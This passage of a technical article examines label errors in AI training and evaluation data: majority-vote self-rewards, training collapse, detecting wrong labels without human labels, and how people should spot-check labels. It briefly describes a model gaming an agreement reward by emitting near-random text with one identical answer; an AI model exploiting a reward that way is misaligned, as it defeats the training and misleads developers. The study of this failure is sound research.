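| Student trained on the weak labeller's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Labeller or student trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

On test items where the labeller was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on weak labels was correct 71.9% of the time, so it learned the task without picking up most of the labeller's errors. On items where the labeller was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was correct 42.2% of the time, so it also learned some things from the labeller that it would otherwise have missed. The last row of the table covers the remaining items, about 11%, which neither model got right.

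Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the labeller's. The correlation between CAPA similarity and the gain in accuracy was −0.85. Much of this correlation arises because a student that starts far behind its labeller both resembles it less and has more to gain. With the difference in accuracy held constant, the correlation was −0.35, still statistically significant. The experiment used single labellers instead of panels, but a panel's shared errors should matter in the same way. If the student already gives the same wrong answer as the panel, training on the panel's label makes that answer more likely.

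### Agreement as the reward

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. It gives the answer 12 six times, 15 three times and 20 once, and the correct answer is 15. The majority answer, 12, becomes the label. Each answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.6. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely, so the model becomes more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15.

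| Answer | Times given | Reward minus average, majority label | Reward minus average, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 6 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| 20 (wrong) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The model becomes more confident in the wrong answer and gives the right one less often. If each round of training raises the odds of the rewarded answer by half, the share of wrong answers of 12 grows from 60% to 92% in five rounds, while the share of correct answers of 15 falls from 30% to 6%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 even if that answer is wrong.

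If the true answer had been 12, the same five rounds would have raised the model's accuracy on this question from 60% to 92%. Training on majority answers teaches a model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would otherwise reach by voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calls this sharpening. It helps as long as the majority is right on most questions.

The early gains in mathematics were large. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the same questions it is tested on, without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. The scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on the science test GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1%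 to 27.7%.

Sharpening doesn't explain all of these gains. On the AMC mathematics competition, a smaller model's single answers after training were over 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority vote before training. Better answers to some questions probably helped with others, and the labels improved as the model did. But some of the gain may have little to do with the votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as correct ones.

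### Why wrong labels can give right rewards

When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were the same as true labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly earned 0.

For example, suppose two of ten answers give the same wrong number, one is right, and the other seven are all different and wrong. The label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right, because those seven wrong answers still get 0. In the earlier example, where six answers agreed on 12, only one of the ten rewards was right, the 0 for the answer 20.

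Reward accuracy makes the training look safer than it is, however. Whenever the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is wrong too. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that a common training method, GRPO, makes this worse when the majority is weak. It divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share f of the answers matches the label, each of them gets the weight

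$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each agreeing answer gets a weight of 0.8 when six answers in ten agree and 2.0 when only two do. If those two answers are wrong, each gets more than twice the weight of an answer from a clear majority.

### Later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on each of three collections of mathematics problems, then tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. Its peak accuracy was about double what it had been before this training. With two of the collections, the peak matched the accuracy from training on true answers.

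On the third and largest collection, DAPO, with 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same moment because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Identical answers always agree with the majority, so they earn the maximum reward. The model also collapsed when it was trained for longer on one of the easier collections.

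Rahman and colleagues saw the same thing with science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

A developer who has some trusted answers can easily notice a collapse like this, because accuracy falls everywhere. An ordinary shared error is harder to notice. In the example with the answer 12, the model gets worse on one question, while its overall accuracy may still be rising.

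### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- They held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at that point.
- They took majority answers from the untrained model once and kept them as fixed labels. Training was then stable and about as effective as before. Giving the same answer to every question no longer pays, because it matches few of the fixed labels.
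- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving through three passes over the data, even when the team chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without using true answers.

None of these corrects a wrong majority, and drawing more answers per question doesn't always do so either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The model may favour the right answer but produce a wrong majority by chance in a small sample, or it may favour the wrong answer. In the second case, more answers make a wrong label more likely, just as extra judges do when each is right less than half the time. If the model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 answers is wrong about 98% of the time.

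Yan and colleagues withhold the reward unless the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 answers per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025, against 16.8% under ordinary majority rewards. On easier tests, the difference was about one point or less, except on one where ordinary training broke down. The rule helps with weak majorities, but the answer 12, with 60% of the votes and a lead of 30 points, would still earn the reward.

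Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but still collapsed in two. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### When does agreement make good training data?

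Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it matters whether errors are scattered. They ran ordinary majority-vote training on five small models and measured accuracy at the end of training, so that late collapses would count. On four mathematics tests with open answers, 18 of 20 runs beat the untrained model and two collapsed. On two multiple-choice tests, only five of ten runs beat it.

Differences in subject don't explain all of this, because one of the multiple-choice tests was the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500 but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the MMLU-Pro questions. Those questions have ten options, so 10.9% is about what the model would score by always choosing the same letter.

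How much a student model improves also depends on its existing knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models specialised in mathematics improved steadily when rewarded for matching the majority answer.

Rahman and colleagues also tested fixed wrong labels. They replaced some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of error a vote would produce. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. This shows that a capable student model can still improve despite many shared errors if enough true labels remain.

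The standard version of Llama 3.2 3B, a weaker student, failed to improve under majority rewards. It did improve after the researchers first trained it on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with fully worked reasoning. The worked solutions had correct final answers, so this remedy also relied on information from outside the vote.

Most of the successes with fixed labels had some such source. Experts supplied examples for the media-bias labels, and Goel and colleagues' labellers had learned from true labels. In the runs where Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models kept their gains, at least 30% of the labels were true. The exception is Shafayat and colleagues' fixed labels, which came only from the untrained model's own votes. With majority rewards alone, nothing in the training can contradict an answer that the model usually gives. *Tool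 Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool that checks the model's answers and can overturn a wrong majority answer. This works only for errors that the tool can detect. A calculator can correct a wrong sum, but it can't check whether an income grade is valid.

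## What can be found without asking a person?

A developer can find many wrong labels without a person's help by comparing them with other sources, such as the answers of stronger models, the output of a program or an official record. But analyzing only the votes of a panel of judge models can't establish which labels are true.

### Why votes alone cannot identify the truth

Suppose three judges answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the developer sees only their votes. Two explanations fit the votes equally well. In the first, the true answer is yes on 6,000 questions, and each judge is independently right 80% of the time. In the second, every true answer is reversed, so 4,000 are yes, and each judge is right only 20% of the time.

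| Votes for yes | Questions | True answer yes, if judges are 80% accurate | True answer yes, if judges are 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,104 | 3,072 | 32 |
| 2 | 2,688 | 2,304 | 384 |
| 1 | 2,112 | 576 | 1,536 |
| 0 | 2,096 | 48 | 2,048 |

Both cases produce the same vote counts, so no calculation from those counts can distinguish them. The same reversal is possible for any table of votes on yes-or-no labels, even if the judges' errors are correlated. Switching every true answer changes each judge's accuracy from a to 1 − a and leaves the votes unchanged.

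Methods that estimate accuracy from votes, such as Dawid–Skene, avoid the problem by assuming that judges are mostly right. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common versions of the assumption: every worker is right at least half the time, the average worker is, or one particular worker is. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that most classifiers beat chance. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) points out that average accuracy above one half may not be enough. If one labeller is always right and the rest guess, the expert can't be identified from the votes. Two experts can be, because they agree with each other.

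These assumptions are usually reasonable for a dataset as a whole, but they fail on items affected by a shared misconception. Suppose the judges are right about most queries but all wrongly reject the 200 that return the income grades E and z. The second explanation is true for those 200, but a method that assumes the judges are mostly right will treat the unanimous verdicts on them as its most certain labels.

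Scores have the same limitation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement by how far each judge's score lies from the panel's average. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 show as much disagreement as scores of 4, 5 and 6, so this measure can't detect an error that adds two points to every score. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that judges' scores generally can't determine the true ranking of the models they grade unless the developer makes assumptions about how the judges behave.

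### What contradictions prove

A developer can learn more from judges' disagreement than from their agreement. If two judges disagree on 40 of 100 yes-or-no labels, one of them is wrong on each of the 40, so they can't both be more than 80% accurate. If they agree on all 100, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this reasoning into a method that computes every combination of accuracies consistent with the judges' verdicts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the method to warn a developer when at least one judge must fall below a chosen standard. The alarm never gives a false warning, but it can't go off if the judges agree on everything.

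A developer can also test whether judges contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both share that error.

Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, they both accept the true claim as well, so the check proves 6 shared errors without labels. If both models reject the true claim in the other 4 pairs, their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the verdicts can expose such errors without an assumption about which claims are true.

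After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It would expose almost none in judges trained to answer consistently, however many errors they shared. The two claims must also contradict each other, because otherwise accepting both doesn't prove an error.

### Labels that stronger models reject

If the best pupils in a class get an exam question wrong more often than the weakest ones, the answer key may be at fault. Land and Bikel apply this idea to benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Their model gives the probability that a model's answer matches the recorded label:

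$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the answering model's ability, and the parameters a, b, c and d describe the item. Its difficulty is b, and a controls how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c is the probability that a very weak model matches the label, often by guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability that an extremely strong model matches it.

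The ceiling, d, should be close to 1 if the label is correct and close to 0 if it is wrong, because strong models should rarely match a wrong label. Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the item if the d = 0 curve predicts the models' answers better.

An example item has two possible answers and the parameters a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5. A weak model has ability −1 and a strong one has ability 1.

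| | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model matches the label | 56% | 44% |
| Strong model matches the label | 94% | 6% |

If the weak model matches the label and the strong one doesn't, the probability of this result is 0.56 × 0.06, or 3%, with a ceiling of 1, and 0.44 × 0.94, or 41%, with a ceiling of 0. The answers then favour a wrong label by about 12 to 1. (The actual method refits a, b and c for each ceiling and uses the answers of 114 models.)

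The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items from seven benchmarks. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the label, reached 91.5%, so the curve fitting adds only a little. The number of models matters more, since precision among the top 100 flags fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The method therefore isn't well suited to an ordinary panel of judges.

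A model also supplied the standard for these figures. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong after reading up to three models' arguments for each label and up to three against it. The method therefore flags labels that strong models reject, and another strong model confirms the flags. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel acknowledge this doesn't rule out biases the models share.

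A shared misconception can make a correct label look wrong. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose labels experts had checked. On these, weak models seemed to guess, while strong ones chose the same tempting wrong option. One can't distinguish this from a wrong label by the answers alone, but only one of the six reached the top 200.

The method can't flag a wrong label that every model accepts. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the language models gave the same answer. On 27 of these, every model rejected the label, and inspection by hand found 22 wrong labels and five debatable ones. On the rest, every model accepted the label, so the models' answers can't show which of those labels, if any, are wrong.

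Flagged labels can also be used to identify models that may have learned from a benchmark's errors. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, but that data isn't public.

### When most models contradict the label

In cybersecurity, official records often provide a standard that doesn't depend on models' opinions. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, had ten models answer 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks. They flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers chose the same answer and it differed from the published label. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against official sources:

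| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published label right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Published label wrong, majority right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Two people reviewed a sample of 50 of these decisions and upheld 46. Replacing the published labels with the majority's answers would have corrected 238 labels and introduced 653 errors. The team checked only questions on which most models disagreed with the label, so the 23.8% isn't the benchmarks' overall error rate.

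This result looks very different from Land and Bikel's 95%, but they measured only their 200 strongest flags and gave stronger models more weight. Berriche and colleagues counted every flag and gave equal votes to all ten of their models, including several small ones. Their questions also often require exact technical codes, which models may not know. The two studies also used different standards of correctness. Official sources can overturn an answer that most models share, while GPT-5.4 without those sources might have accepted it.

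A model's disagreement with a label can be stronger evidence against the label when the model is confident. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when models contradicted a label with over 95% confidence, more than two thirds of those labels were human errors. But on the rubric tasks described earlier, Jev's most confident errors were the ones other models repeated most often, so confidence is unreliable where models tend to make the same errors.

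### Labels that conflict with similar items

A label can also be suspicious because similar items have different labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) give a model one item with its recorded answer, then measure how this changes the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer of a similar item. A sharp fall suggests the two records conflict.

They tried this on HelpSteer2, a dataset of replies with ratings from 0 to 4. Of 8,433 replies with the top rating, the method flagged 344 that made the model worse at predicting other top-rated replies. They then looked for similar replies with low ratings, which gave 70 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18 of these to be real contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 pairs drawn from the unflagged replies.

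This works best on isolated or inconsistent errors. If every query about income grades has the same kind of wrong label, the labels are consistent with one another and none looks unusual.

### Planted errors

To measure how many wrong labels a filter catches, a developer needs labels known to be wrong. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives this as the reason for planting errors. The developer might replace 200 correct labels with wrong ones and count how many the judges reject. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for testing error detectors, calls this approach much more common and scalable than asking experts to recheck labels. It can plant errors evenly or make them depend on the class or the item.

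The catch rate on planted errors is misleading if they are easier to catch than the natural ones. Suppose 100 of a dataset's own labels are wrong. Sixty are slips, which the judges catch 90% of the time, and 40 come from a false belief that the judges share, which they catch only 10% of the time. The judges catch 58 errors, made up of 54 slips and 4 shared errors. If all the planted errors resemble slips, the developer measures a catch rate of 90% and estimates that there were about 64 errors (58 divided by 0.9). The developer therefore expects about 6 to remain, when there are actually 42.

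Natural errors are likely to be harder to catch than planted ones because a model gave them as correct answers, and judge models with similar knowledge may accept them too. A model normally needs the right answer to plant an error on purpose, so it can't deliberately plant the errors it makes when it mistakes a wrong answer for the right one.

The evidence for this gap is indirect. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compared how badly different labels fit a trained model's predictions. By this measure, real errors were harder to tell apart from correct labels than errors planted at random or by class. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on HealthBench, language models repeated 44% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with about 25% expected by chance, so a panel of such models would miss many of these natural errors.

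A model can write the planted errors, but they may be too uniform. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that model-written errors in mathematics fall into tighter clusters than people's errors, so a large set of them may test only a few kinds of mistake. Catch rates can also vary by type of error, which an overall rate would hide. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in radiology reports. Judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one.

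Natural errors from earlier batches are better test items, especially those that the whole panel accepted. Even these may be easier to find than the average error, because someone eventually found them.

### Checks that don't depend on the judges' beliefs

A program or an official record can contradict a belief that every judge holds. These checks also fail, but usually for other reasons.

If the label is a program, the developer can run it on test cases, but the tests may miss a bug. Land and Bikel describe a task asking for a JavaScript function that counts the even and odd palindromes up to n and returns both counts. The program labelled correct ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount);`, which in JavaScript returns only the second number. For n = 3, it returns 2 instead of [1, 2]. It still passed the benchmark's tests, but the models' answers revealed the error.

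The choice of what to compare with the output also matters. The telecom pipeline runs its database queries but compares their results only with one another. If two models misread a question in the same way, their queries can return the same wrong rows.

**Recomputing the value.** A program avoids arithmetic slips, but its result can still be wrong if the formula or an input is wrong. MedCalc-Bench had errors in both. Simple limits on the inputs would catch some of them, since a program could reject the impossible albumin level of 17.1 even when the true value is unknown.

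Some wrong labels can be found by looking up an authoritative source. Berriche and colleagues ranked official vulnerability databases and technical standards first, and advisories from software vendors second. In one question, the published label gives the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes. The official specification defines total length as header plus data, so the answer should be 52 bytes.

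But official sources can disagree. The US National Vulnerability Database lists two assessments of one software flaw. The database's own assessment rates the threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found a threat only to availability. The published label follows the database's own assessment. GPT-5.4 marked the label wrong because the flaw's description mentions only denial of service, which fits CISA's assessment. That argument is reasonable, but the label also has official support.

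A model that reads the sources can also misuse them. On a question with several correct options, the published label was A and D. GPT-5.4 judged that the label left out at least one correct option, but the passage it quoted as evidence supports A, which the label already includes.

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If a proof passes, it almost certainly establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the original question.

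Suppose a question asks whether (n − 1) + 1 = n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The answer is yes. But if a model translates the question for the proof checker Lean using Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and the left side equals 1 when n = 0. Lean will accept a valid proof that the translated statement is false, and a developer who relies on it will record the wrong label. A translation with impossible conditions can also produce a wrong label, because any conclusion follows from them. The developer has to check the translation separately, and judge models that misinterpret the question may approve a wrong translation.

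### Comparing the parts of a task

Tests for AI agents often include instructions, a reference solution, a scoring script and a software environment, which should all match. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for mismatches between these parts and also runs some fixed checks. Finding a mismatch between two files often doesn't require knowing the right answer.

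In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed. The instructions for one task specified a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution read a different file, sampled 100 times a second. Another task required drugs as chemical structure codes, but the scoring script looked for a drug's name. Human reviewers had missed both defects in several rounds of review.

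Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had separately reviewed. The experts' corrections covered 24 distinct issues, and five models together identified 20 of them. This is a better test than the 12 confirmed defects, which don't show how many others BenchGuard missed because BenchGuard found them itself. The audit cost less than $15.

The study doesn't establish how many of BenchGuard's other warnings were false alarms, and Tu and colleagues intend experts to review its findings. BenchGuard also checks whether the reference solution is right, but that check relies on the model's knowledge. If the instructions, solution and scoring script are all based on the same factual error, and the model makes that error too, BenchGuard won't detect it.

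## How should people spot-check the labels?

In the example of five judges and 10,000 items, the majority's label is wrong on 1,668 items, and the judges are unanimous on 392 of those. A developer who asks people to review only the split votes will miss all 392. In a spot-check, a person examines a random sample of all the items, including those with unanimous votes, and the developer uses the results to estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

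The steps are:

1. Decide what counts as a correct label.
2. Divide the items into groups by subject and by how far the judges agreed.
3. Draw a random sample from every group, including the unanimous ones.
4. Have a qualified person answer each sampled item without seeing its label.
5. Compare the answers with the labels, and have a second person settle the differences.
6. Estimate the error rate in each group and overall.
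7. Keep, relabel or discard each group.

### Deciding what counts as correct

Whether a label is right can depend on the standard used to check it. For the methadone conversions in MedCalc-Bench, for example, the right answer depends on which US guidance the checker follows. Before checking begins, the developer should specify which source decides, whether "no answer" is allowed, whether an item can have two right answers, and whether a correct answer in a garbled format counts as an error.

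Nobody can foresee every case the labeling rules need to cover. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people change their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they see. The developer can first try the rules on 20 or 30 items, revise the rules, and leave those items out of the estimate of the error rate.

### Choosing the items

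The simplest way to divide the 10,000 items is by whether the vote was unanimous or split. The table shows what 200 checks in each group would find on average if the checker made no mistakes.

| Group | Items | Labels that are wrong | Checks | Errors found | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 6,072 | 6.5% | 200 | 13 | ±3.4 points |
| Split | 3,928 | 32.5% | 200 | 65 | ±6.5 points |
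| All | 10,000 | 16.7% | 400 | 78 | ±3.3 points |

The overall estimate weights each group by its size: 0.607 × 6.5% + 0.393 × 32.5% = 16.7%. Dividing the 78 errors by the 400 checks would give 19.5%, which is too high because split votes make up half of the sample but only 39% of the dataset. (The margins are approximate. For 13 errors in 200 checks, a more exact interval runs from 3.8% to 10.8%, or about 230 to 660 wrong labels.)

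A plain random sample of 400 items would be nearly as precise here, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Separate samples matter more when an important group is small. A subject that makes up 3% of the dataset would get only about 12 of the 400 checks, and shared errors tend to be concentrated in subjects where the judge models are weak.

A smaller sample is enough to find out whether the unanimous labels contain any errors. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 6.5% are wrong, 45 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the checker notices only half of the errors, 92 checks are enough for the same probability.

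If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. The unanimous group could still contain up to about 60 wrong labels, or about 120 if the checker notices only half of the errors.

Every extra group needs its own sample. Two levels of agreement and five subjects make ten groups, or 2,000 checks at 200 each. A developer who can't do that many could start with about 50 checks per group and draw a larger, fresh sample wherever errors appear. The developer has to choose the items within each group at random. People who pick suspicious-looking items will find more errors per hour, but the developer can't use their count to estimate errors in the whole group.

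### Why the checker shouldn't see the label first

People who see a machine's answer first tend to shift their own answers towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. In the last case, a supposed AI system gave the opposite verdict to the one the statements supported. Among people who judged the case before seeing that verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

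Answering first didn't protect people for long. When the group that had answered first saw the AI's verdict and had to confirm or change it, only 43% chose the right assessment, compared with 34% of the group that saw the verdict first. That difference could be chance. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong verdict outright, and most of those who went wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A developer should therefore save the checker's first answer and not let the checker change it after seeing the label.

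In the other two cases, where the AI's verdict was right, seeing it first helped. Of the people who saw it first, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who answered first. Showing checkers the label may therefore make them more accurate when most labels are right, but the improvement comes from agreeing with the label, so it doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

The effect depends on how clear the evidence is. Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 people and less ambiguous statements. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had already seen its verdict rated the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who hadn't seen it.

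Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether seeing a model's suggestions anchors people's labels. Crowdworkers marked the themes in 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Without help, the crowd chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With GPT-4's suggestions on screen, the crowd chose between 81% and 87% of them. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save any time.

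The suggestions also made the workers agree more often. All five workers chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, but 38% when the screen highlighted those themes in advance. If human checkers have all seen the same label, their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. Simple attention tests didn't expose the problem, because workers failed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

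The participants were crowdworkers doing a task with debatable answers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists may be harder to sway. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may also have been good and simply missed by people. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' attributes from text, the model caught some items that annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something doesn't look vegetarian.

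*WhoSaidIt* showed people the model's output only after they had made their own judgment, so the output could help them without anchoring their first answer. An expert then reviewed a set of items chosen mainly for disagreement. Reviewing disagreements can't catch items on which the person and the model made the same mistake, so the expert should also review a random sample of agreements.

Checking can also turn into rubber-stamping, where people approve labels without really examining them. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Most of its ratings could still be right, since it may rate most prisoners as low-risk. Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made non-experts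 less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. Hiding the label from checkers is simpler and doesn't depend on their discipline.

### Who should check, and who settles the differences?

Hiding the label achieves little if the checker doesn't know the subject. Most people couldn't say which article of a Colombian law applies to a case, and each of their wrong answers would look like a label error. The developer can measure a checker's error rate by mixing in items with known answers.

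When wrong labels are rare, even a good checker's mistakes can make them seem much more common. If 1% of labels are wrong, a checker who disputes 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones will dispute 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9% of all labels, nearly three times the true error rate. Someone therefore has to recheck every disputed label.

The audit of *MIRROR* shows how much a second check can change the result. Its author worked with the automated labels hidden and at first disagreed with 42 of the 420 (10%). On the second pass, the author attributed 40 of these disagreements to faulty extraction of a model's answer and found only one label that was wrong.

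The published error rate of 0.24%, or one in 420, isn't a good estimate for the whole benchmark either. More than half of the 420 items came from one experiment, which also produced 35 of the 40 extraction faults, and the rate isn't weighted by experiment size. The one real error was among 50 items from another experiment, which uses 5,000 questions. That gives an estimated error rate of 2% for that experiment, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 11%. The agreement rates for the separate experiments also imply 43 disagreements, one of which is unexplained.

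The same person did both passes of this audit. A better referee would be a second qualified person who sees the checker's answer and the label in random order, without knowing which is which.

Qualified people can reasonably disagree about some labels. Five people labelled 600 *MIRROR* items without seeing the automated labels, and at least one of them dissented on 14.5% of the items. If two qualified people still disagree after comparing their reasons, the developer should count the item as contested and report the error rate as a range. For example, if 13 of 200 labels are wrong and another 8 are contested, the error rate is between 6.5% and 10.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

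### Keep, relabel or discard

Correcting the errors found in the sample removes only a small share of the wrong labels in the dataset. If the checker finds 13 wrong labels among the sampled unanimous votes, about 379 remain among the rest, so the developer has to decide what to do with whole groups of labels.

Items with split votes are the easier case. About a third of their labels are wrong, so keeping them all is rarely sensible. At two minutes per item, a person would need about 131 hours to relabel all 3,928, compared with 13 hours for the 400 spot-checks. If new items are easy to generate, the developer can discard these items instead.

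For unanimous votes, it helps to check whether the errors cluster by subject. Suppose 40 of the 200 checked items are about tax law and contain 10 of the 13 errors, while the other 160 contain 3. Dropping all tax law items would remove about 1,214 items, about 304 of them wrongly labeled, and leave about 4,858, of which about 1.9% are wrong. A developer who notices the pattern only after seeing the errors should confirm it with a fresh sample from that subject, because a few errors can cluster by chance.

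Several errors may also have the same cause. A checker who finds one query wrongly rejected for returning the income grade E can search the dataset for every query that returns E or z, so one check can lead to hundreds of corrected labels.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A person can check hundreds of labels and a judge can check millions, so it makes sense to combine them. The judge's pass rate, the share of labels it accepts, is usually a biased estimate of the share that are correct. The bias depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct labels it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong labels it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both from items that people have labelled, and then calculating

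$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% checks 1,000 labels, of which 600 are correct. It accepts 540 correct labels and 120 wrong ones, so its pass rate is 66%. The formula gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60, or 60%. If 900 of the labels were correct, the pass rate would be 84%. This judge's pass rate is therefore too high when many labels are wrong and too low when few are.

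The formula magnifies errors when its denominator is small. If a judge accepts 60% of correct labels and rejects 50% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes ten points in the result. Among labels that every judge has accepted, the sensitivity is 100% and the specificity is zero, so the denominator is zero and the formula can't estimate how many of those labels are wrong.

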